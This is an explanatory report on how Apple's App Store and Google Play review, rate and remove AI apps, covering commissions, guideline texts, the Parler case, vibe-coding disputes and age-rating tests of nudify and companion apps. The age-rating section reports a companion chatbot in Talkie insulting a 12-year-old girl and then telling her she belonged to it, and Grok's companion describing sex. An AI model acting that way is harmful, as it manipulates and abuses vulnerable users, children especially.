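# Apple and Google as regulators of AI apps: store rules, enforcement and political pressure

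## What power do Apple and Google hold over AI apps?

Apple's App Store and Google Play are the default places to install software on iPhones and on most Android phones. To put a chatbot or image generator app on those phones, a company has to accept the store's terms and pass app review, in which the store's software and staff check an app or update before it is published. Apple and Google write the terms and do the checking themselves, and either can later remove an app from its store.

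No legislature gave them this job. Lawyers and political scientists call such an arrangement private regulation: a company makes and enforces rules that bind other companies much as law would. It works here because Apple and Google are gatekeepers, meaning private companies that can prevent misconduct by others by withholding something those others need, in this case distribution. (The European Union's Digital Markets Act uses the same word more loosely, for very large platforms on which businesses depend to reach their customers.)

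People who want safer AI look to the app stores because many AI developers have to go through Apple and Google, which already have rules, staff and the ability to remove apps. Some of these developers are tiny, and some are beyond the reach of the courts where their users live. A store can also act within days, and in many countries at once, on a product that no statute yet covers. How much power this gives Apple and Google depends on the phone and the country.

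### How an app gets onto a phone

To publish an iPhone app, a developer joins the Apple Developer Program, signs its licence agreement and uploads the app through the App Store Connect website. The developer includes notes for the reviewer, and Apple's *App Review* page warns that an app may fail review if a necessary login or special instructions are missing. A developer who thinks Apple has misread the rules can appeal to Apple's own App Review Board. Apple also reviews updates.

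Outside a few jurisdictions that have forced Apple to allow alternatives, iPhone apps can be distributed only through the App Store. After a nine-month investigation, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that the App Store is the only app store on British iPhones (*Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform*, 2025). Apple's developer terms prohibit rival stores, and its software licence prohibits sideloading, which means installing an app from outside the phone maker's store, for instance from the developer's website. Apple told the CMA that it had no plans to change either policy in the UK before the end of 2030.

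Apple answered the charge of monopoly by pointing to web apps, which run in the browser, can sit on the home screen like any other icon, and do not go through Apple's review. The CMA considered this argument and rejected it. Of 80 companies that gave evidence, 42 did not think web apps a viable substitute, often because they can use fewer of the phone's functions and are harder to find. Six thought them a good substitute, and 32 had no clear view. In the CMA's survey, 92% of iPhone owners had used the App Store on their current phone and 30% had used web apps. Among those who had used more than one way of getting apps, 97% named the App Store as their main one. The survey covered apps of every kind, but the web is probably a better substitute for a text chatbot than for a banking app or a game, because a text chatbot needs little from the phone beyond a keyboard and a connection.

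In the European Union, iPhone owners can also install apps from rival marketplaces or from the web. Apple still collects 5% of digital purchases in those apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls EU App Store Fees to Settle Digital Markets Act Dispute* (2026).

Android has always allowed apps from more sources than the iPhone. They arrive through Google Play, through other stores such as Samsung's, by sideloading, or already installed by the phone's manufacturer. The CMA's *Appendix A*, the statistical annex to its parallel decision on Google, gives Google Play more than 90% of the downloads that British Android users made from app stores in 2024. Sideloading was more common than that figure suggests. Google counted 200 to 300 million sideloaded apps in Britain that year, against 1,900 to 2,000 million downloads from Google Play. The counts are not exactly comparable, because the sideloading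 figure includes repeat downloads, but roughly one sideload for every six to ten Play downloads is a real second channel, and British iPhones have nothing similar.

Google is loosening that second channel in one way and tightening it in another. After settling a lawsuit with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, it announced a programme for registered rival stores, according to Help Net Security's *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute*. It is also restricting sideloading. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* reports that from 30 September 2026, certified Android phones are due to install an app in the ordinary way only if a verified developer has registered it. Google plans to start with four countries and then extend the requirement to the rest of the world, according to Android Authority's *Android's sideloading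 changes are getting closer as Google shares new timeline* (2026). Anyone who wants an unregistered app has to load it from a computer with a developer's tool or go through an "advanced flow" of warnings and a one-time setup. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* presents the requirement as an identity check and promises that sideloading will stay. The requirement still gives Google power over developers who don't use Google Play.

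### How many phones the two companies cover

Android ran on 74% of smartphones sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, Apple's iOS on 21% and Huawei's HarmonyOS on 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. The iPhone took 54% of sales in the United States but 8% in India. In China, Android had 60% and HarmonyOS 22%, but Google Play does not serve mainland China, so those Android phones add little to Google's power over apps.

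Web traffic is a guide to which phones people use, rather than which they buy. MobiLoud, a vendor of app-building services, cites figures from the web analytics firm StatCounter that put Android at 68.5% of mobile web traffic from January to September 2026 and iOS at 31.3%. The iPhone matters more to a company that sells subscriptions than its share of traffic suggests. Google Play had over half of British app downloads in 2024, but the App Store accounted for 60 to 70% of what customers spent through the stores' own payment systems, according to the CMA.

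The CMA thought a third company was unlikely to break into the market, because people avoid phones without apps and developers avoid phones without users. It pointed to the failures of Microsoft and Amazon in smartphones. It also considered whether AI might weaken Apple's position, and saw no development likely to remove Apple's market power within five years. On those grounds it gave both Apple and Google "strategic market status" in October 2025. The status does not imply wrongdoing, but it lets the CMA impose rules of conduct on them.

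### The commission

When a customer buys something digital inside an app, such as a month's access to a better AI model, the store usually takes a share. The traditional share, 30%, is still the maximum. In the United States, Apple's standard rate is 30%, and members of its Small Business Program pay 15%. MacRumors' *Apple Begins Lowering App Store Commission to 15% for Eligible Developers* (2020) described the program at launch as open to developers earning up to $1 million a year. In the EU, Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU* sets the standard rate at 26% from 1 October 2026.

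Google introduced new developer fees in the United States, the UK and the European Economic Area on 30 June 2026. It takes 20% of most one-off purchases by users who installed the app after that date, 25% of those by users who already had it, and 10% of subscriptions. It charges another 5% if it handles the payment. These terms will not apply in most of the world until September 2027.

The difference matters for AI companies because many of them rely on subscriptions. On a $20 monthly plan sold inside an American app, Apple's standard commission is $6 and Google's is at most $3.

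In the United States, a developer can avoid Apple's commission by sending customers to its own website to pay. Apple charged no fee on such purchases as of mid-November 2026, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). That may change, because the Supreme Court agreed in June to review lower-court rulings that found Apple had wilfully defied a 2021 order on its fees, as Constantin reported in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding* (2026). The Court will hear argument on 11 January 2027. Apple has meanwhile proposed a commission of up to 15% on these sales, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking Outside* (2026).

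Few developers pay any commission. On Google Play in Britain, more than 90% of developers had no customer payments in 2024. The commission comes from a small group of developers, and a store would lose income by removing their apps. Developers of free apps pay no commission but face the same review, so the stores' power over what an app may do does not depend on the commission.

### What a store can do to an app

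The mildest measure Apple and Google take is a message to the developer, and the most severe is expulsion. The measures differ mainly in whether they affect people who might install the app or people who already have it.

| Measure | People without the app | People who already have it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for changes | Can install it as before | Notice nothing until the developer changes something |
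| Rejecting an update | Can install the previous version | Stay on the previous version |
| Raising the age rating | Adults can install it; parental controls may block it on a child's phone | Adults notice nothing; parental controls may block it on a child's phone |
| Limiting search results or advertising | Can install it, but are less likely to come across it | Notice nothing |
| Removing the app | Cannot install it from the store | Usually keep a working copy, without further updates from the store |
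| Closing the developer's account | Cannot install any of the developer's apps from the store | Usually keep working copies, without further updates from the store |

A store need not take these steps in order. In its *App Review Guidelines*, Apple threatens developers who "cheat the system", for example by tricking reviewers, with both removal and expulsion. Apple can also use the harshest measures to collect its commission, as well as to protect users. Under its EU payment terms, the penalties for a developer who fails to pay the commission include removal, expulsion and deducting the debt from what Apple owes the developer in other markets.

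The milder measures are the hardest to study. Removals are public, but requests for changes are private, and a drop in search results is hard to distinguish from a drop in popularity. Developers' complaints about app review and ranking led the CMA to seek commitments on both from Apple and Google. The CMA published the final version of Apple's commitments in April 2026, according to its *Apple's mobile platform* case page.

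Removing an app from a store stops new installations and prevents the developer from releasing updates through the store, but it does not delete the app from phones that already have it. Most AI apps rely on a model that runs on a remote server, so the developer can keep changing the product for existing users without updating the app. An app with a few thousand users that depends on new ones may not survive removal, but one with hundreds of millions could continue for a long time, losing users gradually as they replace their phones and find that they cannot install it again.

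### Three forms of AI product

The simplest case is an app that is the AI product, such as ChatGPT. One company trains the model, builds the app and is responsible to the store for both. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2026) cites a 112% rise in downloads of AI chatbot apps in 2024.

AI can also be one feature of a larger app. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, where people also read news, post and send messages. Apple and Google review and rate X as a single app, and any removal would apply to the whole app.

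A wrapper app has no model of its own. It sends what the user types or uploads to another company's model over the internet, through a connection called an application programming interface (API), and shows the response. As AlMulla and colleagues explain, an API spares the developer from hosting or adapting a model, so a very small team can release a wrapper quickly. Relying on another company's model also makes the app harder to review, because the reviewer sees only a few answers on one day, while the model's output varies and its supplier may replace it the following week. AlMulla and colleagues also note that generative AI components often lack a formal specification to test against.

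Suppose a store forbids apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and all three products turn out to make them. The chatbot company can retrain its model or block the requests. If it refuses, the store can remove the product that broke the rule, though people can still open it in a browser.

Removal, the store's strongest measure, is poorly suited to a problem with X's image generator. It would also keep new users from X's posts and messages, while people who already had the app would keep the image generator. A higher age rating would also apply to the whole app. The store therefore has good reason to negotiate over the image generator alone, and X's owner could comply overnight because it can change Grok on its own servers.

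The wrapper is the easiest of the three to remove, since few people would miss it. Its developer cannot retrain the model and can only filter its inputs and outputs or switch to another supplier. But removing the wrapper does not change the model. The company that runs the model loses one customer, and any other wrapper that calls the same model can produce the same pictures until the store finds and removes it too.

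## What do the store rules demand, and who decides a case?

Before Apple or Google removes an app, or negotiates with its owner over one feature, someone at the company has to decide that the app broke a rule. Both companies publish their rules, but their decisions are much harder to see. They wrote most of the rules for ordinary software and have since interpreted them more broadly or amended them to cover AI.

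### Apple's guidelines

Apple groups its App Review Guidelines under five headings: safety, performance, business, design and legal. These guidelines bear most directly on AI apps:

| Guideline | What Apple requires | AI apps it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Objectionable content | Nothing offensive, upsetting, "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy"; no pornography | Companion apps, image generators |
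| 1.2 User-generated content | A filter for objectionable material, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users, published contact details | Image generators, social networks with built-in AI |
| 2.5.2 Downloaded code | No downloading or running of code that adds or changes features | Apps that write software |
| 2.5.19 Hidden features | No features concealed from reviewers and switched on after approval | Nudify apps disguised as something else |
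| 4.7 Chatbots and mini-apps | The developer answers for every chatbot or small program offered inside the app | Apps that host many AI characters |
| 5.1.2(i) Data sharing | Disclosure and explicit permission before personal data goes to a third party, including "third-party AI" | Wrapper apps |

Apple's standard for objectionable content is openly subjective. It rejects whatever it considers "over the line" and explains the line by quoting a Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity, "I'll know it when I see it". It defines pornography as explicit material meant to arouse, and the definition doesn't depend on consent. A nudify app therefore breaks guideline 1.1 in the same way as an app that makes sexual pictures of invented people. A non-sexual fake that degrades someone might still fall under Apple's ban on mean-spirited content likely to humiliate a targeted person.

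Apple wrote guideline 4.7 for software that an app offers but does not contain, such as small web games, but the guideline also lists chatbots. It is unclear how broadly it applies to them. Developers must filter objectionable material, respond to reports and give Apple an index of everything on offer. These requirements fit a companion app with a large catalogue of characters better than they fit ChatGPT. AI health apps must also meet guideline 1.4.1, under which Apple may review medical apps more strictly and expects them to remind users to see a doctor.

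Apple's disclosure requirement for third-party AI dates from November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*). It applies to almost every wrapper app. A photo editor of this kind must tell the user where a picture is going and ask permission before sending it, but the user may not be the person in the picture.

Apple applies only some of these rules to iPhone apps that people in the EU and Japan get from outside the App Store, through a narrower check called notarisation. In the February 2026 version of the guidelines, notarisation covered hidden features, downloaded code and data sharing. It did not cover Apple's main content rules, including those on pornography and the moderation duties in guideline 1.2.

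### Google Play's policies

Google's AI-Generated Content policy requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Its older *User Generated Content* policy requires developers to make users accept terms of use, to define and prohibit objectionable content, and to moderate continuously. Google defines user-generated content as content that at least some of an app's users can see. That definition fits a social network better than an app that makes a picture for one person, so a separate AI policy helps cover the second kind of app.

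Google's sexual content policy bans apps that "claim to undress people". The word "claim" makes the ban easier to enforce, since Google's staff can act on a store description without proving that the app works. Aquino (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, writes that Google also takes action when an app advertises "nudifying" on any platform, even if the app cannot do it. If the developer makes no such claim, reviewers have to find the feature themselves.

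Aquino, a senior director of trust and safety at Google, described in August 2026 how Google reviews AI apps. Developers have to give reviewers an account with access to every AI feature, including those behind a paywall or limited to certain places. Google also tests apps again after publication, because generative features can change. It advises developers to keep records of their safety tests and to add their own filters instead of relying on the model supplier's. An app that Google suspends for prohibited content also loses access to Google's advertising and payment systems. Aquino warned that thorough reviews and appeals may take longer.

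Repeated testing makes sense for an app that its developer can change from a server. Google says it has reviewed "thousands" of apps but does not say how many failed, so nobody outside the company can judge how well the testing works.

### Apple's October 2026 change

On 16 October 2026 Apple revised its guidelines to name nonconsensual intimate imagery for the first time. It announced the revision among other developer news, on a page headed *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Apple presented the revision as a clarification, saying that pornographic apps, including nudify apps, had "long been prohibited", as had bait-and-switch apps, which show reviewers one thing and users another.

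*Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) compares Apple's announcement with guideline 1.2 and finds the announcement stronger. In the announcement, Apple says apps "must proactively prevent and remove" such imagery. In the guideline, Apple lists it among the "particular challenges" of apps that let people make or share content, and asks for the same four safeguards as before. Developers are responsible for removing content that breaks the guideline. Those who lack appropriate safeguards, or fail to fix a violation after a warning, "may be considered in violation" of Apple's code of conduct.

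Guideline 1.2 now expressly covers "AI content creation apps", which is probably the most useful addition, though it got less attention. Developers can no longer argue, as they could under the old wording, that a picture made by a model is not user-generated content and that the duties to filter and to respond to reports therefore do not apply.

The rule on hidden features changed less. Apple moved it from guideline 2.3.1 into a new one, 2.5.19, and specified that it covers features added after approval. The penalties are still removal of the app and expulsion of the developer. Apple had also set out its procedure for content violations by June, when MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reported that apps without a plan for dealing with violations could be removed, and that egregious or repeated violations were grounds for immediate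 removal.

A third change does reach beyond the App Store. Apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation now face both removal from the store and a block on alternative distribution. Apple's announcement includes child sexual abuse material in this category. Apple made no similar promise about sexual images of adults.

Three days before the announcement, the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies, asked Apple to comment on the group's research into nudify apps, according to its report *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). The inquiry may well have prompted the announcement. But the revision also dealt with payment links and promotional images, so Apple was probably already preparing an update.

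Critics were unimpressed. Sherman (2026), campaign director at the advocacy group UltraViolet, pointed out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple's existing policies already prohibited these apps. The blogger Tsai (2026) argued in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* that app review can only punish bait-and-switch after it happens. Both criticisms have merit. Clearer wording gives Apple's staff firmer grounds for removing an app once they know what it does, but it does not help them find out what an app does.

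### How a case moves through Apple's review

Apple described its review procedure in unusual detail in April 2021, after Senator Mike Lee and Representative Ken Buck asked why it had removed Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Apple (2021) is the company's own defence of a disputed decision, and some details of the procedure will have changed since, but it is still useful because it follows one case through every level of review.

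An ordinary case begins when a developer submits an app or an update. Automated systems screen it for issues such as possible malware, privacy problems or sanctions breaches, and then a human reviewer examines it. In 2021 the review team had hundreds of full-time employees working in more than 80 languages, and it received over 100,000 submissions a week. If there were 500 reviewers, each would have handled about 40 submissions per working day, or one every 12 minutes. That is very little time to find out how a chatbot responds to attempted misuse, though it may be enough to check whether a simple app such as a calculator crashes.

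App review was mostly quality control, at least at the time. Apple rejected about 40% of submissions, mostly for bugs and crashes, which works out to around two million rejections a year. About 80% of the rejected apps passed after changes. Apple rejected far fewer apps, about 30,000 in 2020, under the two content guidelines it later used against Parler, and it eventually approved most of those too.

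A reviewer who rejects an app sends the developer a message that cites the guideline and explains the reasons. The developer can fix the problem or appeal to the App Review Board, whose investigators look at the app's history. The investigators can uphold the rejection, reverse it or refer the developer to another Apple team for help. A case that is especially complex or might set a precedent may go to the Executive Review Board, which is made up of experts and senior employees.

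Apple can also open a review without a submission from the developer, after complaints from customers, reports from the authorities, social media posts or press coverage. It reviewed Parler in January 2021 after someone alerted it to posts on the app. Reviewers found many that encouraged violence, glorified Nazism or called for attacks on particular people. Apple considered these a breach of guideline 1.1.1 on objectionable content, and inferred from their number that Parler's moderation also failed guideline 1.2.

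On 8 January, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to remove the posts and explain how it would improve its moderation. Apple cited the severity of the violations and earlier warnings. Parler's reply did not satisfy Apple, and the review team, the App Review Board and the Executive Review Board then decided to remove the app. Apple told the lawmakers that it had not consulted Google or Amazon about the decision.

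People who already had Parler could keep using it after the removal, and its website stayed open. In negotiations with Apple, Parler proposed changes to its app and its moderation. On 14 April, a little over three months after the removal, Apple told the company that it would approve the new version.

According to Apple, the board that hears appeals took part in the original decision. If Parler had appealed in the normal way, it would have been asking the board to overturn its own judgment. This may be unavoidable when a company wants to act within a day and involves its senior staff from the start. But it made the appeal a weak safeguard in a case where the stakes were high.

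The evidence against Parler was also easy to collect, because anyone could read the posts. With a private chatbot or an image generator, the reviewer usually has to produce the evidence by trying to get the app to produce output that violates the rules. If those attempts fail, other prompts may still succeed.

Apple has made some concessions to developers, although their proposals and appeals still go to Apple. Since 2020 developers have been able to propose changes to the guidelines, as MacRumors (2020) reported, and Apple no longer holds up bug fixes over violations unless the violations raise legal or safety issues. Since 2021 developers have also been able to appeal if they think Apple treated them unfairly, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines, Says Developers Can Now Appeal* (2021).

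### Apps that write other apps

Some of Apple's most consequential decisions about AI products in 2026 concerned guideline 2.5.2, the rule on downloaded code, and had little to do with harmful content. The rule is meant to stop an app from turning into a different one after Apple has approved it.

That caused trouble for "vibe coding" apps, in which the user describes a program in plain language and an AI model writes it. In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Apple had blocked updates to two of them, Replit and Vibecode. Replit showed each finished program in a browser window inside its own app, and expected approval if it opened the program in a separate browser instead. Reviewers indicated to Vibecode that Apple would probably approve its updates if the app stopped generating software for Apple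 devices.

Apple replied that it had no rule against vibe coding and cited guideline 2.5.2 and its developer licence. Under the licence, an app may download code only if the code does not change the app's primary purpose.

A third app, Anything, fared worse. It arrived on the iPhone in November 2025, and its co-founder Dhruv Amin said people had used it to publish thousands of apps in the App Store. Apple began blocking its updates in December. According to *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (Tsai, 2026), Amin then submitted a version that opened the generated programs in a web browser, much as Replit was expecting to do. Apple rejected that version too and removed the app on 26 March. Yet v0, a similar tool from Vercel, reportedly faced no such restriction.

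Apple approved Replit's update in May, the app's first in four months. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had called Apple's explanation a "total lie" and was willing to go to court, according to iClarified's *Replit Resolves App Store Dispute With Apple, Releases Agent 4 for iPhone* (2026). It is unclear what, if anything, Replit changed. Gadget Hacks noted that Vibecode was still unable to release updates in April, and that Apple had published no guidance for this kind of app.

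Apple may have been protecting its business. Vibe coding apps compete with Xcode, its own programming tool, and let people make software that never passes through the App Store or earns Apple a commission. The request that Vibecode stop making software for Apple devices fits this explanation better than a worry about code running inside the app. Apple may also have had an innocent reason. AppleInsider observed that Apple designed app review for static apps that it could approve before anyone used them. A reviewer cannot check programs that do not exist yet. Both motives could have been at work, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

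The scope of guideline 2.5.2 is odd from a safety standpoint. When a chatbot company replaces the model on its server, it may change the product far more than a program preview would, but the guideline does not apply because the phone downloads no new code. Guideline 2.5.19 might apply if the new model adds a feature that Apple never reviewed. If the chatbot has the same features but gives worse advice, neither guideline helps much.

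### What outsiders can see

Both stores publish enforcement totals each year. Apple issues an App Store transparency report, and Google announces how many apps it has blocked and how many developers it has banned. In October 2026, Apple said that in the previous year it had kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse.

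These numbers are large, but it is hard to learn anything about AI from them. Apple did not say how many of the 150,000 apps used AI, what counted as a safety issue, or how many of the closed accounts had ever published an app. Above all, a count of the apps Apple stopped does not show how many it missed. A store's total could rise because the store became stricter or because more people submitted bad apps.

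The public rarely sees individual decisions. Apple sent its ultimatum to Parler through a private portal, and it became public only because people associated with Parler shared it. Developers and the press made the vibe coding disputes public. Cases where a developer quietly complied or gave up are unlikely to be reported, so the known cases over-represent companies that had the money or the audience to complain.

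### Are vague rules a strength?

Apple deliberately keeps its guidelines vague. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run its app review and wrote guidelines for it, said in posts that Tsai quotes that reviewers needed room to judge new kinds of apps. He also said a precise rulebook would have been easier for bad actors to "lawyer around".

This is a good argument, and AI makes it stronger. Nobody drafting the App Store's early rules against pornography could have listed the ways people would misuse image models. With a broad standard, Apple can remove a new kind of abusive app on the day it finds one, without first amending its rules. The October revision supports this. If nudify apps were already banned, as Apple and its critics agree, Apple did not need the new wording to act against them.

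The same breadth makes inconsistency hard to prove or correct. The apps Anything, Replit and v0 let people do broadly similar things, but Apple removed one, delayed another for months and apparently left the third alone. Technical differences may have justified this, but Apple has not published any. Developers of other kinds of apps have similar complaints. *2 Months of Identical Copy-Paste Rejections for a Game Emulator*, a post on Apple's forum, describes two appeals that brought no meaningful response, while apps built the same way kept receiving updates under guideline 4.7. This is only the developer's account, and nobody outside Apple can check it.

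Courts also work with vague standards, and "I'll know it when I see it" comes from a judicial opinion. But judges usually give their reasons in public, other courts can overrule them, and a vague standard becomes more predictable as decisions accumulate. Apple's reviewers may follow internal precedents too, since the Executive Review Board exists partly for cases that could set them, but developers cannot read those precedents or cite them in an appeal.

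Shoemaker defends vague rules on the condition that the reviewer tells the developer what was wrong. He believes Apple has stopped doing this in some of its most serious cases. He described a letter in which Apple expelled the developer of an AI photo app for a pattern of manipulative or misleading behaviour, without identifying an app, version, date or screenshot. In his time, he wrote, a separate fraud team decided such expulsions, and only for real fraud such as manipulated ratings. Since about mid-2026, he has seen the review team issue them itself, with "no apparent oversight".

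Shoemaker no longer works at Apple and infers its internal arrangements from the cases he sees, so he may be wrong about who checks the decisions. Whether or not he is right, the letter omits details that a developer who made a sincere mistake needs in order to correct it, and that a developer caught cheating already knows. Apple has a reason not to explain how it detects fraud, but it could identify the app and version at fault without revealing its methods.

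## Do age ratings keep minors away from unsuitable AI apps?

Age ratings often fail to keep minors away from unsuitable AI apps, for two reasons. Some apps have a rating that is far too low, because the store calculates it from the developer's own answers. Others are rated correctly, but children use them anyway because nobody has switched on the parental controls or because the app accepts whatever birth date a user types in. An age check at the store, which several American states now want, could help keep children out of correctly rated apps, but it would not fix a rating that is too low.

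### How an app gets its rating

An age rating is the minimum age for which an app is labelled suitable. Parental controls rely on these ratings. For example, if a parent limits a child's phone to apps rated as suitable for 13-year-olds, the phone allows or blocks each app based on its rating, regardless of what the app actually does.

Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* sets out how the App Store arrives at the label. The developer fills in a questionnaire about what the app contains and what people can do in it. For most kinds of sensitive content, such as violence or nudity, the developer also says whether it is infrequent or frequent. Apple then generates the rating from the answers. These are the answers that matter most for AI apps:

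| Rating | What the app may contain |
|---|---|
| 4+ | Nothing objectionable, though it may have chat between users, user-generated content and advertising |
| 9+ | Infrequent suggestive themes; health and wellness topics |
| 13+ | Social media; infrequent sexual content or nudity; infrequent medical information |
| 16+ | Unrestricted web access; frequent suggestive themes; frequent medical information |
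| 18+ | Frequent sexual content or nudity; a virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic exchanges |
| Unrated | Graphic sexual content, however infrequent. Apple does not publish these apps |

Apple introduced the five-step scale in July 2025, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising. Phones running software older than iOS 26 still show the previous scale of 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+.

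Google Play takes its age ratings from the International Age Rating Coalition, and its American labels include Everyone, Teen and Mature 17+. Both Google and Apple rely on developers to describe their own apps, which the Tech Transparency Project calls "essentially a self-reporting system".

In a few countries, a public authority can overrule the developer. Brazil's justice ministry and South Korea's game rating committee can each issue an official rating that replaces the one calculated from the developer's answers. The same answers can also produce different ratings in different countries. An app with frequent suggestive themes is rated 16+ in most of the world, 12+ in South Korea and 18 in Brazil.

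The worst nudify apps produce full nudity, which puts them in Apple's unrated category and bars them from the App Store. To get such an app listed, its developer has to leave the feature out of the age-rating questionnaire. If Apple does not know about the feature, it will both approve the app and rate it too low. The same omission therefore explains both the presence of these apps in the store and their low ratings, which the Tech Transparency Project describes as a "double failure".

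### Why the questionnaire fits AI badly

The questionnaire works reasonably well for a game, because the studio created every scene and knows whether there is nudity and roughly how much. A chatbot developer has no fixed set of scenes to check, because the output depends on what each user asks for and often on another company's model. One person may use the app for a year without seeing anything sexual while another sees little else, so it is hard to know whether "infrequent" or "frequent" is the truthful answer.

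*苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 雷科技, retells a case that would have been difficult to declare in advance. A 12-year-old girl asked a character in the companion app Talkie for the nastiest thing it could say. The character called her a useless waste who would never amount to anything. When she wrote that she was crying, it apologised, praised her looks and told her that she belonged to it. Apple's nearest categories cover insult-based humour and stories about abuse. Neither really describes abuse of the user, which the girl had requested.

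Apple's list of capabilities includes web access, social feeds, messaging, location sharing and advertising, but not generative AI. Its definition of "Dating and Relationships" covers companions, whether their sexual or romantic exchanges are "scripted or generated". This helps with an app sold as a virtual girlfriend, but less with a general chatbot that will play the same role on request.

Apple could ask developers what a determined user can get out of the app. But honest answers might put many general chatbots at 18+, and parents who switched on the controls would then block chatbots used for homework along with AI girlfriend apps. A minimum rating with an exception for restricted versions looks more workable. Apple has already done something similar for social media. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 Apple added questions that put any app with a social feed at 13+ or above, and that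 answers became mandatory in September. The questionnaire also has a separate entry for apps that turn the feed off for users under 13. Open-ended chatbots could likewise have a minimum rating, which developers could lower by giving children a limited version.

### Companion apps and their ratings

In July 2025, xAI added sexualised companion characters to its Grok app, which was then rated 12+. The journalist Casey Newton tested one of them, Ani, and found that it would describe sex with the user, including bondage. 9to5Mac called the rating inconsistent, and by Newton's description it was, because Apple's old scale allowed infrequent or mild sexual content at 12+ and put anything frequent or intense at 17+.

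9to5Mac also wrote that emotionally vulnerable young people seem especially prone to one-sided attachments to such characters, a problem that a higher rating would not solve. Apple's questionnaire covers what an app contains, but not how attached users become or how long they stay.

The largest set of figures on companion apps comes from Deepsee.io, a company that checks the quality of advertising space. Its July 2026 study, which PPC Land describes in detail, covered 4,346 AI character and companion apps. On the App Store, 1,469 of 2,882 listings (51%) were rated 12+ or lower, including 1,058 rated 4+, the label for apps with nothing objectionable. The share was higher on Google Play, where Deepsee's totals imply that about 1,120 of 1,464 listings (77%) were rated Teen or lower. One app whose title advertised sexual chat without a filter was rated Everyone and had a reported million downloads.

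Deepsee sells screening services to advertisers, so it has an interest in finding ratings unreliable. It also identified companion apps from their titles and descriptions, and some of the apps rated 4+ may be harmless. These weaknesses matter less for its comparison between the stores. Of 306 apps that were in both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on the App Store. Only four differed in the opposite direction. Character.AI, among the best-known companion apps, was rated Teen on Google Play and 17+ on the App Store.

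Deepsee also found 252 App Store apps whose rating had changed, with 132 becoming more lenient and 120 stricter. Fifty-seven had gone straight from 17+ to 4+. It is doubtful that all 57 companion apps went from adult content to nothing objectionable, though a developer can have a good reason to lower a rating, such as removing a feature.

Apple's record was better for popular apps than for obscure ones. Apps rated 17+ made up 49% of its companion app listings but had 81% of the user ratings, a rough measure of use. So most people using companion apps on iPhones were probably using one that Apple labelled for adults. On Google Play, Character.AI and Talkie each had 50 million downloads and a Teen rating.

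The stores could catch many of these errors with little effort and without new laws or identity checks. Deepsee recommends that advertisers compare an app's ratings across the two stores, and Google could do the same. Its reviewers could start with the 106 mismatched apps and also search titles for words such as "girlfriend".

### What a 13-year-old could download

The Tech Transparency Project tested the ratings by creating two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy in the United States. It published the results on 19 October 2026. It turned on parental controls for one Apple account and one Google account. These controls limited each account to apps rated for the boy's age and required a parent's account to approve every download and purchase. Neither Apple nor Google had suggested the controls during set-up.

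The researchers then entered 14 search terms on each account. Some were blunt, and others were terms that someone looking for a photo editor might use. Both stores blocked four of the bluntest terms, and Apple blocked a fifth. The researchers downloaded the first 15 apps that came up for each search, including advertised ones, and tested them with AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, one of two earlier tests that were not about minors, used a narrower search, with seven terms and ten results.

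Across the four accounts they reached 135 different apps that they classed as nudify apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) gives the number for each account:

| | Apple account | Google account |
|---|---|---|
| No parental controls | 61 apps | 47 apps |
| Parental controls on | 24 apps | 51 apps |

Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, has the same figures for the accounts with controls.

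With Apple's controls on, the account reached about 60% fewer apps than the one without them, but it still reached 24, which is a lot for a phone that a parent believes is safe. Google's controls made no visible difference. The controlled account reached slightly more apps than the other, presumably because search results vary between accounts.

These apps were also easy to find. With five terms blocked, the Apple account without controls had nine searches left, which could have turned up at most 135 different apps. The researchers classed 61 of the apps they tested on that account as nudify apps, which is at least 45%. The figure for Google is at least 31%. Both companies also showed ads for such apps to the teenage accounts.

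The figures for the controlled accounts assume parental approval, because the researchers approved the download from the linked parent account whenever an app's rating made it available to a 13-year-old. A real parent might have refused, but would have little reason to suspect an app that looks like an ordinary photo editor and has a rating that suits the child's age. According to the group, purchases of paid features inside the apps did not alert the parent account. Apple said those purchases should have needed approval and that it was investigating.

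The total of 135 includes apps that could only put someone in a bikini or lingerie, and the group did not say how many could produce full nudity. Apple objected to the "nudify" label for some of the editing apps. There is a case for counting the milder apps, because a fake picture of a classmate in lingerie can do serious harm. But Apple's 13+ rating allows infrequent sexual content and partial nudity, so some of these apps may have had a defensible rating. The test also did not measure how many teenagers use the apps, or whether they make pictures of other minors with them.

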